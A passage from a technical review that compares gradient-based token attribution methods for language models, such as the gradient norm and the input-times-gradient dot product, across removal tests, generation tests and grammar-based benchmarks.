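| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 18.7 | −10.7 | 50.7 | 41.0 |
| bAbI-1 (artificial stories) | 66.1 | 71.2 | 64.2 | 52.1 |
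| bAbI-2 | 66.3 | 66.7 | 57.8 | 48.1 |
| bAbI-3 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 34.0 | 22.4 |

On RoBERTa, the gradient scored higher on all eight datasets. The 95% confidence intervals overlap on Anemia, Diabetes and bAbI-3 but not on the other five.

For the LSTM, the better method depended on the task. The dot product was far better on both sets of film reviews, which agrees with the planted-shortcut tests on similar data. The gradient was clearly better on Diabetes and SNLI, and on SNLI the dot product did worse than random masking. Madsen and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task, so they make no general recommendation. In their tests, integrated gradients took about 50 times as much computation and did best on RoBERTa for film reviews and SNLI, but worst on all three bAbI tasks.

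With retraining, the pattern of masks can reveal the correct label, because the scores explain that label. Suppose a method masks "bad" in negative reviews but leaves it in positive ones. A new model can learn that any review still containing "bad" is positive, which may raise its performance. This leak can only make a method look worse, but it could distort a comparison if it affects one method more than another.

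Retraining also evaluates an attribution method for a type of model on a dataset, rather than for the particular model that a developer wants to understand. A fall in performance means that the masked tokens held information that a new model could not recover from the rest of the text, but the original model may have relied on other tokens.

### Models trained to accept masked tokens

In 2023, Madsen and colleagues removed the need for retraining by fine-tuning RoBERTa in advance on batches in which half the texts were intact and the other half had a random share of their tokens masked, from none to all. On 16 datasets, this training did not reduce performance on intact text. On fully masked text, the models now did about as well as always choosing the most common class. A statistical test of the models' internal activity also found that masked texts were mostly in-distribution for them.

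They could then mask tokens in steps and measure the same model's performance at each step. The table shows the area between each method's performance curve and the curve for random masking, in percentage points. Higher is better, and a negative value means the method did worse than random masking. Leave-one-out masks each token in turn and scores it by the change in the output.

| Token score | SST2 | bAbI-2 |
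|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm, L2 | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Gradient norm, L1 | 12.1 | 28.5 |
| Dot product, signed | −3.7 | 19.7 |
| Dot product, absolute value | 7.1 | 27.3 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Integrated gradients, absolute value | 13.7 | 29.1 |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Leave-one-out, absolute value | 16.6 | 28.5 |

Signs should help in this test, because removing only the supporting tokens can push the model towards the opposite label. They helped leave-one-out and integrated gradients but hurt the dot product. On SST2, ranking by the signed dot product was worse than ranking at random, while ranking by its absolute value was better than random. The size of the dot product therefore contained some information about importance, but its sign was unreliable. The planted-shortcut results for BERT gave indirect evidence of the same problem.

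After dropping the sign, the dot product still trailed the gradient norm by 5 points on SST2, while the remaining difference on bAbI-2 was within the margin of error. According to the 2023 paper, the retraining experiment also used the dot product's absolute values, so unreliable signs can't explain the gradient's lead on RoBERTa there either.

Madsen and colleagues say input-times-gradient appears to be the worst of the methods they tested, and find this curious because integrated gradients also multiplies by the input and did much better. Layer normalisation may explain the difference. RoBERTa normalises its summed input vectors as BERT does, so the word vector's dot product with the gradient only cancels the combined score of the other vectors. If the reference for integrated gradients was a one-hot code of zeros, as it was in the retraining experiment, each step along the path shrinks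 the word vector but leaves the position vector unchanged. The normalised sum then changes along the path, and the method can reflect the word's effect. Madsen and colleagues suggest trying integrated gradients without the multiplication, which would directly test whether multiplying helps.

Leave-one-out has an advantage here because it masks tokens, as the test does. Its high scores show that it predicts the effect of masking, which is useful to a developer who cares about that effect, but they are not independent evidence of faithfulness. The gradient norm and the dot product lack this advantage, so comparing them with each other is fairer.

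### Which results survive a change of aggregation

Guided backpropagation, also tested by Atanasova and colleagues and by Zaman and Belinkov, shows how much signed averaging matters. It changes the gradient only at ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. BERT and XLM-R use a smoother function instead, so on these models guided backpropagation should reduce to the ordinary gradient. With L2 aggregation, its figures do match the gradient norm's, to four decimal places in Zaman and Belinkov's tables and to within half a point for BERT in the removal test by Atanasova and colleagues.

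Its mean is therefore a signed gradient mean. On BERT it scored 53.4 for e-SNLI, 67.7 for movie reviews and 57.6 for tweets, about as poor as the dot product. The scores in the "gradient, mean" column of the earlier table are far better, so that column almost certainly averages absolute values, although Atanasova and colleagues do not say so. They suggest that means perform poorly because averaging so many numbers smooths out the differences between tokens. But averaging absolute values involves just as many numbers and scored well, so cancellation between positive and negative components is a more likely cause.

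The L1 norm, the L2 norm and the mean of absolute values gave nearly the same results in these studies.

Multiplying the gradient by the input gives worse results only when the method takes their dot product. The gradient norm does not consistently beat the product norm on any of these models. It does consistently beat the dot product on English BERT and RoBERTa, except on the movie reviews, which are uninformative, and it still does better on most datasets when the dot product is replaced by its absolute value. This advantage does not extend to XLM-R, and on LSTMs the better method depends on the dataset and the test.

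## Tests on text-generating models

A classifier chooses among a few labels, but a text-generating model assigns a logit to every token in a vocabulary of many thousands, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Scoring the input tokens therefore requires deciding which output to differentiate and how to handle answers with many tokens. In some experiments, these decisions change the results more than multiplying the gradient by the input does.

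### Choosing the output

The simplest quantity to differentiate is the logit of one target token. Two candidate tokens at the same point in a text can have quite different explanations. In one example from *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.2 has to guess a person's politics. The gradient norm for "liberal" picks out "Columbia" in the input, while the gradient norm for "conservative" picks out "the South".

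A logit on its own doesn't determine what the model writes. If a change to the input raises every logit by the same amount, the probabilities stay where they were. The log-probability avoids this problem. With zⱼ for the logit of token j, pⱼ for its probability and t for the target,

gradient of log pₜ = gradient of zₜ − Σⱼ pⱼ × (gradient of zⱼ).

The gradient of the target token's probability compares the target with a probability-weighted average over the whole vocabulary. The analyst can also compare the target with a single alternative, f, by differentiating the difference in logits, zₜ − z_f. This difference equals log(pₜ/p_f), so its gradient shows how each input token affects the odds between the two. If the model gives almost all its probability to these two tokens, both approaches rank the input tokens the same way, as logits and probabilities do in a two-class model.

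Contrastive scores cancel whatever favours both candidates equally. When a model chooses between "is" and "are", for example, words that indicate that a verb comes next raise both logits, so their effect drops out of the difference. The words that decide between singular and plural should remain, so researchers have also used the rules of grammar to evaluate contrastive scores.

With the gradient norm, subtracting the gradients and then taking the norm gives a different result from taking each norm and then subtracting. If the target's gradient is (3, 1) and the alternative's is (3, 0), their difference is (0, 1), which has a norm of 1, while the difference between their norms is 3.16 − 3 = 0.16. The dot product gives the same result in either order, since e · gₜ − e · g_f = e · (gₜ − g_f). Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh subtract the gradients before taking the norm.

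A single target token is a poor choice when many tokens would do equally well. In one example from Liu and colleagues, Llama-3.2 continues a series of two-digit numbers and spreads its probability over about 20 of them. Explaining only "84", the number that came next, ignores most of the prediction. Liu and colleagues propose two gradient-norm scores that need no target. Temperature Scope differentiates the length of the final vector, which the model uses to compute the logits. A longer vector in the same direction makes the probabilities more concentrated. Fisher Scope differentiates the vector's component along the direction in which a small movement changes the whole set of probabilities most.

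### Adding up over a response

The log-probability of a whole response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. The contrast extends to this case directly. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GRAINS*, use

log P(preferred response | input) − log P(dispreferred response | input),

where the two responses might be a harmless answer and a toxic one. They applied integrated gradients to this difference and summed over dimensions, keeping the sign. On questions that test truthfulness, removing the most negative tokens made Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B favour the preferred response more, and removing the most positive ones had the opposite effect. So signed scores can be informative in models of this kind, at least when they come from gradients averaged along a path.

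When a response has several tokens, an input token's dot-product scores for each generated token add up to its score for the whole response. Gradient norms don't add up this way, so a "gradient norm for the response" could mean either the norm of the summed gradients or the sum of the norms. If an input token's gradient is (3, 0) for one generated token and (−3, 0) for the next, the norm of the sum is 0 and the sum of the norms is 6. The norm of the sum is right for the total log-probability, which a small change to this token would leave unchanged, but the sum of the norms is better for finding tokens that affected the text at any point.

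Both methods also miss the prompt's indirect effect on a response through the tokens generated earlier. Each generated token becomes part of the input for the next, but the gradient holds those earlier tokens fixed. If one word of the prompt determined the first word of the answer, and that word determined the rest, both methods may attribute the later words entirely to the first word of the answer.

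### Soft removal with a fixed share of text

The broadest comparison comes from Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on five datasets. Three require one-word answers: the film-review datasets IMDb and SST2, and BoolQ, which contains yes/no questions about a passage. The other two require free text: answers to questions about stories (TellMeWhy) and continuations of Wikipedia biographies (WikiBio). For free text, they scored and tested individual generated tokens, so they didn't have to choose how to add up norms.

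Their test is a version of comprehensiveness and sufficiency that removes tokens at random. It treats each attribution score, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the probability of keeping that token, and replaces the embeddings of the other tokens with zeros. It then measures how far the next-token probabilities have moved from their original values p to new values p′, using the Hellinger distance:

H = √(½ Σⱼ (√pⱼ − √p′ⱼ)²).

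Let H₀ be the distance when every embedding is zero. Sufficiency is 1 − H/H₀, or 0 if that is negative. Comprehensiveness is H/H₀ after reversing the probabilities, so that high-scored tokens are the most likely to be removed. Higher is better for both, whereas lower was better for sufficiency in the classifier tests. Comprehensiveness can exceed 1 because a partly zeroed input sometimes changes the output more than a fully zeroed one.

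Earlier versions of this test were flawed because methods with higher average scores kept more of the text. On IMDb reviews with Llama, random scores kept 80 words on average, the raw gradient 21 and input-times-gradient 19. Random scores also got the highest sufficiency, 0.132 compared with 0.087 and 0.086, clearly because they kept more text.

Huang and Chan correct for this by raising every score to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a set share π. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 average 0.5, and squaring them gives 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, which average 0.36. Each method then keeps the same expected share of the text. They repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and report the area under the resulting curve. Raising scores to a power preserves their order, but the gaps between them still affect the result, so the test partly measures how well the scores work as probabilities.

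The table shows averages over the five datasets. In the rows marked "fixed attention", the model reuses the attention weights from the intact text, so removing a token takes away its content without changing the attention to other tokens.

| Model | Sufficiency, raw gradient | Sufficiency, input-times-gradient | Comprehensiveness, raw gradient | Comprehensiveness, input-times-gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
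| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.500 | 0.504 | 0.878 | 0.878 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.467 | 0.467 | 0.490 | 0.493 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fixed attention | 0.575 | 0.582 | 0.516 | 0.523 |
| Mistral-7B, fixed attention | 0.553 | 0.551 | 0.644 | 0.611 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.603 | 0.595 | 0.385 | 0.372 |

Only one gap in the table exceeds 0.013, and it comes from a single dataset, SST2. With fixed attention, the raw gradient has higher average comprehensiveness on Mistral because it scored 0.891 on SST2, while input-times-gradient scored 0.730. Random scores did better than both, at 1.031. Without SST2, the averages are 0.582 and 0.581.

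### Comparing the tie with random scores

Two methods can get the same result because they are equally good, or because the test doesn't distinguish good scores from bad ones. Including random scores in the test helps separate these possibilities. If the random scores do about as well as both methods, the tie is uninformative.

On the 70-billion-parameter Llama, random scores averaged 0.510 on sufficiency, clearly below the two gradient methods' averages of 0.603 and 0.595. On IMDb, though, random scores got 0.707, slightly higher than the raw gradient (0.704) and input-times-gradient (0.698). On comprehensiveness, random scores averaged 0.377, between the two methods, and beat both on three of the five datasets. The sufficiency averages are therefore some evidence that the two methods are similar in quality, but the comprehensiveness averages add almost no support for that conclusion. The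 raw gradient scored higher than input-times-gradient in nine of the ten combinations of dataset and measure on this model, but never by more than about 0.025.

The paper's first version used three random removals per text instead of 15 and reported very different averages. On Llama-3.1-8B, input-times-gradient had an average comprehensiveness of 0.974 and the raw gradient 0.756. The entire difference came from the biographies, where the scores were 1.829 and 0.660. In the revised version, both methods average 0.878. The number of removals may not be the only thing that changed, but because the gap disappeared in the revision, the earlier results are not good evidence that the methods differ.

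Huang and Chan also ran tests that depend only on how each method ranks the tokens. They deleted the top-ranked tokens first, 5% at a time, and recorded how often the answer changed. On Llama-3.1-8B, input-times-gradient did better than the raw gradient, with an average area of 0.265 compared with 0.246, and 0.231 for random scores. The raw gradient did worse than random on both review datasets, scoring 0.168 against 0.177 on IMDb and 0.274 against 0.287 on SST2. When they started with no tokens and added the top-ranked ones first, both methods did far better than random on every dataset. On Mistral the two methods were nearly level in both tests, so the paper's best result for multiplying by the input appears on only one model.

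### What Inseq may have computed

Huang and Chan computed both scores with Inseq, an open-source library for attributing the output of text-generating models. They used its default settings for these two methods and do not say how they reduced each vector to a single score. If the defaults take an L2 norm, they compared the norm of the gradient with the norm of the product. These should rank tokens in much the same order, so a tie would not be surprising.

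Some evidence supports this suspicion. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, used the same library and state that they took the L2 norm. The classifier tests also support it, since the product norm stayed close to the gradient norm there and the dot product usually did not. But a test that barely separates either method from random scores could produce a tie with the dot product too. Rerunning the comparison with the dot product specified would settle the matter and take little time, since each method took 0.63 seconds per IMDb review on Llama-3.1-8B.

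Until someone does that, the result doesn't count against the dot product or in its favour.

### Gradient norm and product norm on six models

Liu and colleagues define Semantic Scope as the L2 norm of the gradient of the target token's logit, and "Input × Grad" as the norm of the product of that gradient and the input. They compared the two on six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. LAMBADA contains story passages whose last word is hard to guess without reading the whole passage. IWSLT2017 contains talks in German followed by an English translation, and the model must predict the last word of the English.

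The researchers replaced the embeddings of the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and measured the fall in the log-probability of the correct word. The table combines the results for all three levels and omits the minus signs, so a higher number means a larger fall and a better score.

| Model | LAMBADA, gradient norm | LAMBADA, product norm | LAMBADA, random | Translation, gradient norm | Translation, product norm | Translation, random |
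|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 1.30 | 1.28 | 0.26 | 1.06 | 1.04 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 1.16 | 1.12 | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.68 | 1.72 | 0.35 | 1.24 | 1.35 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.34 | 1.39 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.11 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 1.64 | 1.56 | 0.42 | 1.30 | 1.36 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 1.78 | 1.70 | 0.29 | 1.06 | 1.17 | 0.18 |

The gradient norm and the product norm each won six of the twelve comparisons. They averaged 1.28 and 1.30, compared with 0.28 for random scores. This tie is much more informative than the one on comprehensiveness, because both methods are far from chance and very close to each other.

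The better method varied by model family. The gradient norm was ahead in all four Llama comparisons, and the product norm was ahead in all four Qwen comparisons. On both Gemma models, the gradient norm did better on LAMBADA and the product norm did better on translation. The standard errors are 0.01 or 0.02, so most of the Llama differences are too small to trust, but several of the Qwen and Gemma differences are large enough.

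Embedding length could explain part of this. Setting an embedding to zero moves it by its full length, and only the product norm takes that length into account. The product norm should therefore better predict the effect of this kind of removal in a model whose embeddings vary a lot in length. Liu and colleagues don't report embedding lengths, so this is a guess.

Changing which output was explained had a larger effect than multiplying by the input in several cases. For Qwen2.5 3B on LAMBADA, Temperature Scope scored 1.55, compared with 1.34 for the target logit's gradient norm and 1.39 for the product norm. The best of the three Scopes beat the best older method by a statistically significant margin in ten of the twelve comparisons. The winning Scope was always Fisher or Temperature, which explain a different output, and nobody tested whether multiplying their gradients by the input would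 improve them. These results therefore don't show that raw gradients are better than multiplied ones.

### A tie caused by the replacement

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment using a padding token's embedding instead of zeros. The pattern for Llama and Qwen changed little. The gradient norm matched or slightly outperformed the product norm in the Llama comparisons. The product norm did better in all four Qwen comparisons, by as much as 1.80 to 1.58 on translation with the 3B model.

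On LAMBADA with Gemma-3 1B, the gradient norm, the product norm and integrated gradients all scored 0.80 or 0.81 when padding tokens replaced the chosen tokens. With zeros, they had scored 1.64, 1.56 and 0.69 respectively. Only the replacement changed between the two experiments, while the passages and attribution scores stayed the same. Integrated gradients must have chosen tokens that mattered less when set to zero, even though it appeared as good as the other methods with padding tokens.

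Random scores reached 0.63 with padding on this model, up from 0.42. Gemma's padding embedding may disrupt the model so much that it hardly matters which tokens the tester replaces. Whatever the cause, this second tie is not evidence about how the gradient norm and the product norm compare in quality. Random scores alone would not have revealed this problem, which became apparent because a method with clearly different results elsewhere also tied.

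### Damage to the model in general

On Llama-3.2 1B, zeroing the tokens with the highest gradient norms lowers the log-probability of the correct word five times as much as zeroing random tokens. This is surprising, because the gradient norm barely beat random scores on the same model in the subject-verb test by Arras and colleagues.

The two results are compatible if the gradient norm finds tokens that the model needs to work at all. Transformers often direct a lot of attention to the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens mean. Such tokens are called attention sinks, and removing one could damage almost any prediction. The log-probability of the correct word would fall and the attribution method would score well, even though the token carried no information specific to that word.

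The strong results for the Scopes that ignore the target would fit this account. Liu and colleagues interpret them differently, arguing that the model's likely predictions depend on the same tokens that move the whole distribution. Both explanations could be partly right. A control that ranked tokens by position alone, with the first and last few at the top, would help separate them. So would measuring whether removing tokens lowers the probability of the correct word more than that of its closest competitor.

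None of this favours either norm, since the product norm would benefit in the same way. But it means the tie shows only that the two norms are about equally good at finding tokens whose removal harms the prediction, not that they explain the prediction equally well.

### Replacing tokens with fluent text

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh avoid zeros and padding by using a second language model, an "editor" they trained to fill in masked words so that the text fits a given label. To test an attribution method, they mask the top-scored 10% of tokens and use the editor to fill them in to fit the runner-up label. If the prediction doesn't change, they mask another 10%, up to a total of 50%. A method does well if the editor can change the prediction by rewriting only a few tokens.

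They applied this to two versions of Gemma-2b, one fine-tuned on each dataset and one instruction-tuned without that training. Both generate the label as the next token. The table gives the percentage of tokens masked, averaged over 200 texts and then over three editors. Lower is better, and a text whose label never changes counts as 50%.

| Model and dataset | Gradient norm, L1 | Gradient norm, L2 | Dot product | Random |
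|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, SST-2 | 33.5 | 33.9 | 41.0 | 45.0 |
| Fine-tuned, IMDB | 30.6 | 31.3 | 36.3 | 43.2 |
| Fine-tuned, AG-News | 44.0 | 43.6 | 43.3 | 44.7 |
| Instruction-tuned, SST-2 | 41.2 | 41.4 | 43.2 | 44.6 |
| Instruction-tuned, IMDB | 42.8 | 42.8 | 41.6 | 45.8 |
| Instruction-tuned, AG-News | 44.5 | 44.5 | 43.4 | 43.1 |

In the first two rows, the gradient norm needed between 4 and 9 percentage points less masking than the dot product with every editor on both sets of film reviews. Random scores needed about 12 points more than the gradient norm, a gap large enough for the test to separate the methods. The dot product fell between the two, much closer to random on SST-2 and roughly in the middle on IMDB.

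The tie on AG-News, a dataset of news stories sorted into four topics, is uninformative because no method did much better than chance. With the instruction-tuned model, random scores did better than both the gradient norm and the dot product. The editor may rarely succeed in turning a sports story into a business story by rewriting half of it, regardless of which half.

The dot product also has its only clear lead on the instruction-tuned model, about 1.2 points on IMDB. The lead is small but holds with all three editors. The experiment does not explain why the order reverses when the same architecture is trained differently. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh report no margins of error, and 200 texts is a small sample.

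As in the classifier tests, reliable signs should have helped the dot product here. The tests did not include a version with absolute values, so it is unclear whether wrong signs or wrong magnitudes limited the dot product's performance on the fine-tuned model.

### How unusual the altered texts are

The same study tested whether the altered texts were abnormal for the model, meaning that the model assigned them a lower probability than 99% of 200 original texts. When a mask token replaced the SST-2 tokens with the highest L1 gradient norms, 95% of the resulting texts were abnormal for the instruction-tuned Gemma. For the texts rewritten by the editors, the figure was between 1% and 8%. Almost no texts were abnormal for the fine-tuned model, however they were altered. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh attribute this to fine-tuning, which makes a model less sensitive to changes in style.

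On the instruction-tuned model, the ranking of attribution methods also depended on the type of replacement. The three editors gave largely similar rankings, while masks, deletions and similar replacements gave rankings that correlated poorly. This is a reason to give less weight to small differences in experiments, such as Huang and Chan's, that zero out tokens in instruction-tuned models.

A fluent replacement may change the prediction by triggering a shortcut in the classifier. The test would then credit the attribution method with a change caused by the editor's choice of word. Agreement among the three editors doesn't rule this out, because all three were trained on the same kind of examples. The test also covers only classification, so it can't show how the methods compare on longer responses.

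### Attributions as hints for a translation model

Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested attribution methods by using their scores to help a second model translate. For every word of a translation, they computed how much each source token mattered to a trained translation model, the teacher. They then trained a smaller or similar-sized student from scratch on 220,000 sentence pairs, combining these scores with its attention weights. If a method captures how the teacher relates the two languages, its scores should help the student translate correctly.

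With scores from a Marian-MT teacher, the best attribution methods raised the student's BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with a reference translation, by up to 20.0 points for German to English and 28.8 for French to English. The student also receives these scores at test time, and in the main experiments they are derived from the reference translation it is trying to reproduce. The gains therefore measure how much usable information about the answer the scores give the student, and ordinary translation quality would not rise this much.

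Teacher attention and value zeroing, which removes what a token passes on through attention, gave some of the largest gains. Several gradient-based methods, including the raw gradient and input-times-gradient, gave smaller gains and had similar scores. Both the raw gradient and input-times-gradient used an L2 norm over dimensions, so this again compares the gradient norm with the product norm. Nourbakhsh and colleagues also tried averaging over dimensions, which for input-times-gradient ranks tokens as the dot product does, and found that the L2 norm always worked better.

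The similar scores do not show that the two norms are equally faithful. The researchers trained another network to reproduce each method's attribution scores from a sentence and its translation. Methods whose highest scores it reproduced more accurately helped the student more. A student that works by attention may therefore benefit most from scores that resemble attention, and faithful scores could look useless if they come in a form the student has difficulty using.

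One comparison in the study keeps the formula constant and changes the layer. Input-times-gradient multiplies the gradient by the input at the first layer. The researchers applied the same product to the activations at the encoder's last layer, whose output the decoder uses to write the translation. With the Marian-MT teacher, this version ranked at the top alongside attention and value zeroing. Moving the product to a later layer made a much larger difference than including the multiplication at the first layer.

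## Tests against grammar and human judgement

Unlike removal tests, tests against grammar and human judgement leave the text unchanged. A linguist or reader decides which tokens should matter, and an attribution method does well if its highest scores fall on those tokens.

These tests measure plausibility, which indicates faithfulness only if the model works the way people expect. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) describes a classifier that probably doesn't. It was trained on a collection of newsgroup posts in which the surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times, 11 of them in posts about electronics, so it probably learned to treat the name as a sign of electronics. One attribution method marked the name as important but the human annotator did not, so a test based on the annotator's choices would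 penalize the method.

Grammar gives firmer expectations, because a verb has to agree with its subject, but a model can infer whether the verb should be singular or plural from other words. In "few if any events in history are", the word "few" already signals a plural. Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, describe a model that correctly predicted a singular verb for a sentence about "the fact that this happened two years ago". All three methods they tried gave the top score to a singular noun that was not the subject. Either the methods failed or the model got the right answer from the wrong noun, and we can't determine which by checking the scores against grammar.

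*NormXLogit* (2024) calls grammatical evidence of this kind "ground truth". The evidence shows which words matter to the grammar of the sentence, but the model may have relied on other words. In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), two language models labelled the evaluation set instead of people, so high agreement there means matching other models' labels.

### Mixed documents and verb agreement

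Poerner and colleagues built two tests that need no human labels. For the first, they shuffled the sentences of a test set, joined them ten at a time into hybrid documents, and had a classifier label each one. An attribution method scored a hit if its top word came from a document whose true label matched the classifier's prediction. For the second, a recurrent network read a Wikipedia sentence up to the verb and predicted whether the verb would be singular or plural. When the prediction was right, a method scored a hit if it gave the subject the highest score. They also used a small set of newsgroup posts in which a person had marked the relevant words.

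The table shows the share of hits when the methods explain logits. A GRU is a simpler relative of the LSTM.

| Test | Model | Random | Gradient norm (L2) | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed Yelp reviews, 2 classes | GRU | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| | LSTM | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| | Convolutional | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Mixed newsgroup posts, 20 topics | GRU | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| | LSTM | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
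| | Convolutional | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Words marked by a person | GRU | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| | LSTM | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| | Convolutional | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Subject of the verb | GRU | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| | LSTM | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

In the full results, the dot product beat the gradient norm for all 27 combinations of model and test, one of its clearest wins on text.

Poerner and colleagues suspect that the gradient norm fails because it can't separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. The Yelp results fit this well. With two classes, the probability of "negative" is one minus the probability of "positive", so the two gradients are exact opposites and have the same norm. The top word is therefore the same for both labels. On hybrid reviews, which usually contain strong words on both sides, the norm stayed near chance.

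The missing sign can't be the whole explanation, though. The convolutional network's gradient norm has no sign either, yet it scored 0.79 on the newsgroup posts, compared with 0.25 for the LSTM's. Something about the recurrent networks' gradients must also have lowered the norm's scores.

Subjects often stand right before their verbs, so a method that happens to favour nearby words would have an unfair advantage in the verb test. Always choosing the last word before the verb scores 0.66, better than the LSTM's gradient norm and not far below its dot product. Poerner and colleagues argue that imperfect labels make the absolute scores unreliable but leave comparisons between methods valid. That holds only if the imperfections affect all methods equally.

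### Cues and attractors

Ding and Koehn extended the verb test to larger language models, including a three-layer LSTM and a 16-layer Transformer. They sorted the nouns before a verb into cues, which have the same number as the correct verb, and attractors, which have the other number. If the model predicts the right number, the highest cue score should exceed the highest attractor score. If the model predicts the wrong number, the reverse should hold. They built a similar test for the gender of pronouns.

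A language model's choice of verb depends on meaning as well as number. After "At the polling station people", for example, the word "station" helps make "vote" more likely than "sing". To isolate the grammar, Ding and Koehn replaced the model's final layer with a small one trained to predict only number or gender.

The main experiments use the dot product, but an appendix repeats the test with the gradient norm. The table gives the percentage of cases passed; guessing would pass about half. The smoothed columns use SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients from 30 copies of the embeddings, each with random noise added.

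| Model and dataset | Dot product | Gradient norm | Dot product, smoothed | Gradient norm, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, number, news text | 45.2 | 68.3 | 78.0 | 54.3 |
| LSTM, number, templates | 30.4 | 64.3 | 95.0 | 54.9 |
| LSTM, gender, documents | 28.8 | 45.9 | 79.9 | 39.4 |
| LSTM, gender, templates | 40.3 | 68.0 | 98.4 | 62.5 |
| Transformer, number, news text | 55.1 | 60.4 | 84.2 | 59.2 |
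| Transformer, number, templates | 72.3 | 67.1 | 89.5 | 65.4 |
| Transformer, gender, documents | 67.4 | 50.7 | 95.6 | 52.9 |
| Transformer, gender, templates | 78.1 | 48.1 | 99.4 | 43.7 |

For ordinary gradients in this table, the norm did better than the dot product on all four LSTM datasets but worse on three of the four Transformer datasets. These results differ from Ding and Koehn's preliminary study, in which they say the norm did much worse.

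The LSTM's dot product was below chance everywhere. Each template sentence has one cue and one attractor, so reversing every sign would turn the 30% on number agreement into about 70%. The signs carried information, but they were wrong more often than right. Poerner and colleagues found the opposite on a much smaller LSTM, and Ding and Koehn warn that results from small models may not carry over to larger ones.

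Some of the gradient norm's success may come from word position. On the number templates, the LSTM's gradient norm passed 90% of cases where the model was wrong but only 47% where it was right. Always choosing the nearest noun gives a similar but more extreme pattern, passing 86% of the wrong cases and 14% of the right ones.

Smoothing improved the dot product's score in every row and lowered the norm's score in all but one. Multiplying by the input therefore helped a great deal when the gradient was smoothed. The studies of layer-normalisation repairs did not make this comparison. However, this test requires signed scores, so the smoothed dot product may have won because it can give an attractor a negative score, and not because it finds important tokens better.

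### Word alignments in translation

An earlier experiment depends much less on the sign. *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation* (Ding, Xu and Koehn, 2019) used sentence pairs in which people had linked each word to its translation. For each word of the translation, a good method should give its top score to the linked source word. The table shows the alignment error rate (in percent, lower is better), averaged here over six translation directions.

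| Model | Mean of absolute gradients | Dot product | Mean of absolute gradients, smoothed | Dot product, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 36 | 33 | 38 | 28 |
| LSTM | 41 | 48 | 41 | 33 |
| Transformer | 49 | 75 | 36 | 36 |

Without smoothing, the dot product did far worse than the absolute gradient on the Transformer. With smoothing, the two tied on the Transformer, and the dot product did better on the LSTM. Noise in the gradient seems to hurt the dot product more, as we would expect if it distorts the angle between the gradient and the embedding. The tie on the Transformer also suggests that the dot product's large advantage there in the cue test came mainly from having a sign.

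Human alignments record how two sentences correspond, which may differ from how a model produced one from the other. Each model also had to generate the human translation, including words it might have given a low probability.

### One word rather than another

*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) introduced the contrastive scores, which take the gradient of the gap between two candidate tokens. After "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking". The ordinary dot product for "barking" usually gives the most weight to the last word, "from", which explains only why the next word ends in "-ing". Contrasting "barking" with "crying" highlights "dog", and contrasting it with "walking" highlights "stop".

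Yin and Neubig tested such scores on pairs of sentences that differ by one word, only one of which is grammatical, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". Simple rules identify the earlier word that determines which sentence is correct, here "Katherine". The metric is mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct token, so always ranking it first scores 1 and always ranking it second scores 0.5. The table averages their results over 11 grammatical patterns.

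| Token score | GPT-2 | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Gradient norm (L1) | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Gradient norm, contrastive | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Dot product | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Dot product, contrastive | 0.66 | 0.57 |

Neither method did much better than chance. The contrastive dot product was ahead on GPT-2 and the contrastive norm was ahead on GPT-Neo.

The averages also hide an effect of the evidence's position. For phrases such as "this mouse", where the evidence is the word just before the prediction, GPT-2's ordinary dot product scored 0.98. With an adjective in between, as in "this upset child", the score fell to about 0.35, which is below random. The high score evidently came from favouring the last word, whatever its grammatical role.

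Yin and Neubig also added up the scores on the evidence tokens, and the gradient norm did very well by this measure. On pronoun gender in GPT-2, the contrastive norm got 0.83 and the contrastive dot product −0.02, although their reciprocal ranks were nearly equal. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, point out that this measure favours the norm because the norm's scores are never negative. They dropped the measure and repeated the test on more models. They also discarded two of the verb patterns, since in "many people have" a model could use either "many" or "people" to choose the verb. Their own method, which tracks how much each token adds to the logits at each layer, consistently matched the grammar better than the gradient norm, the dot product or removing tokens.

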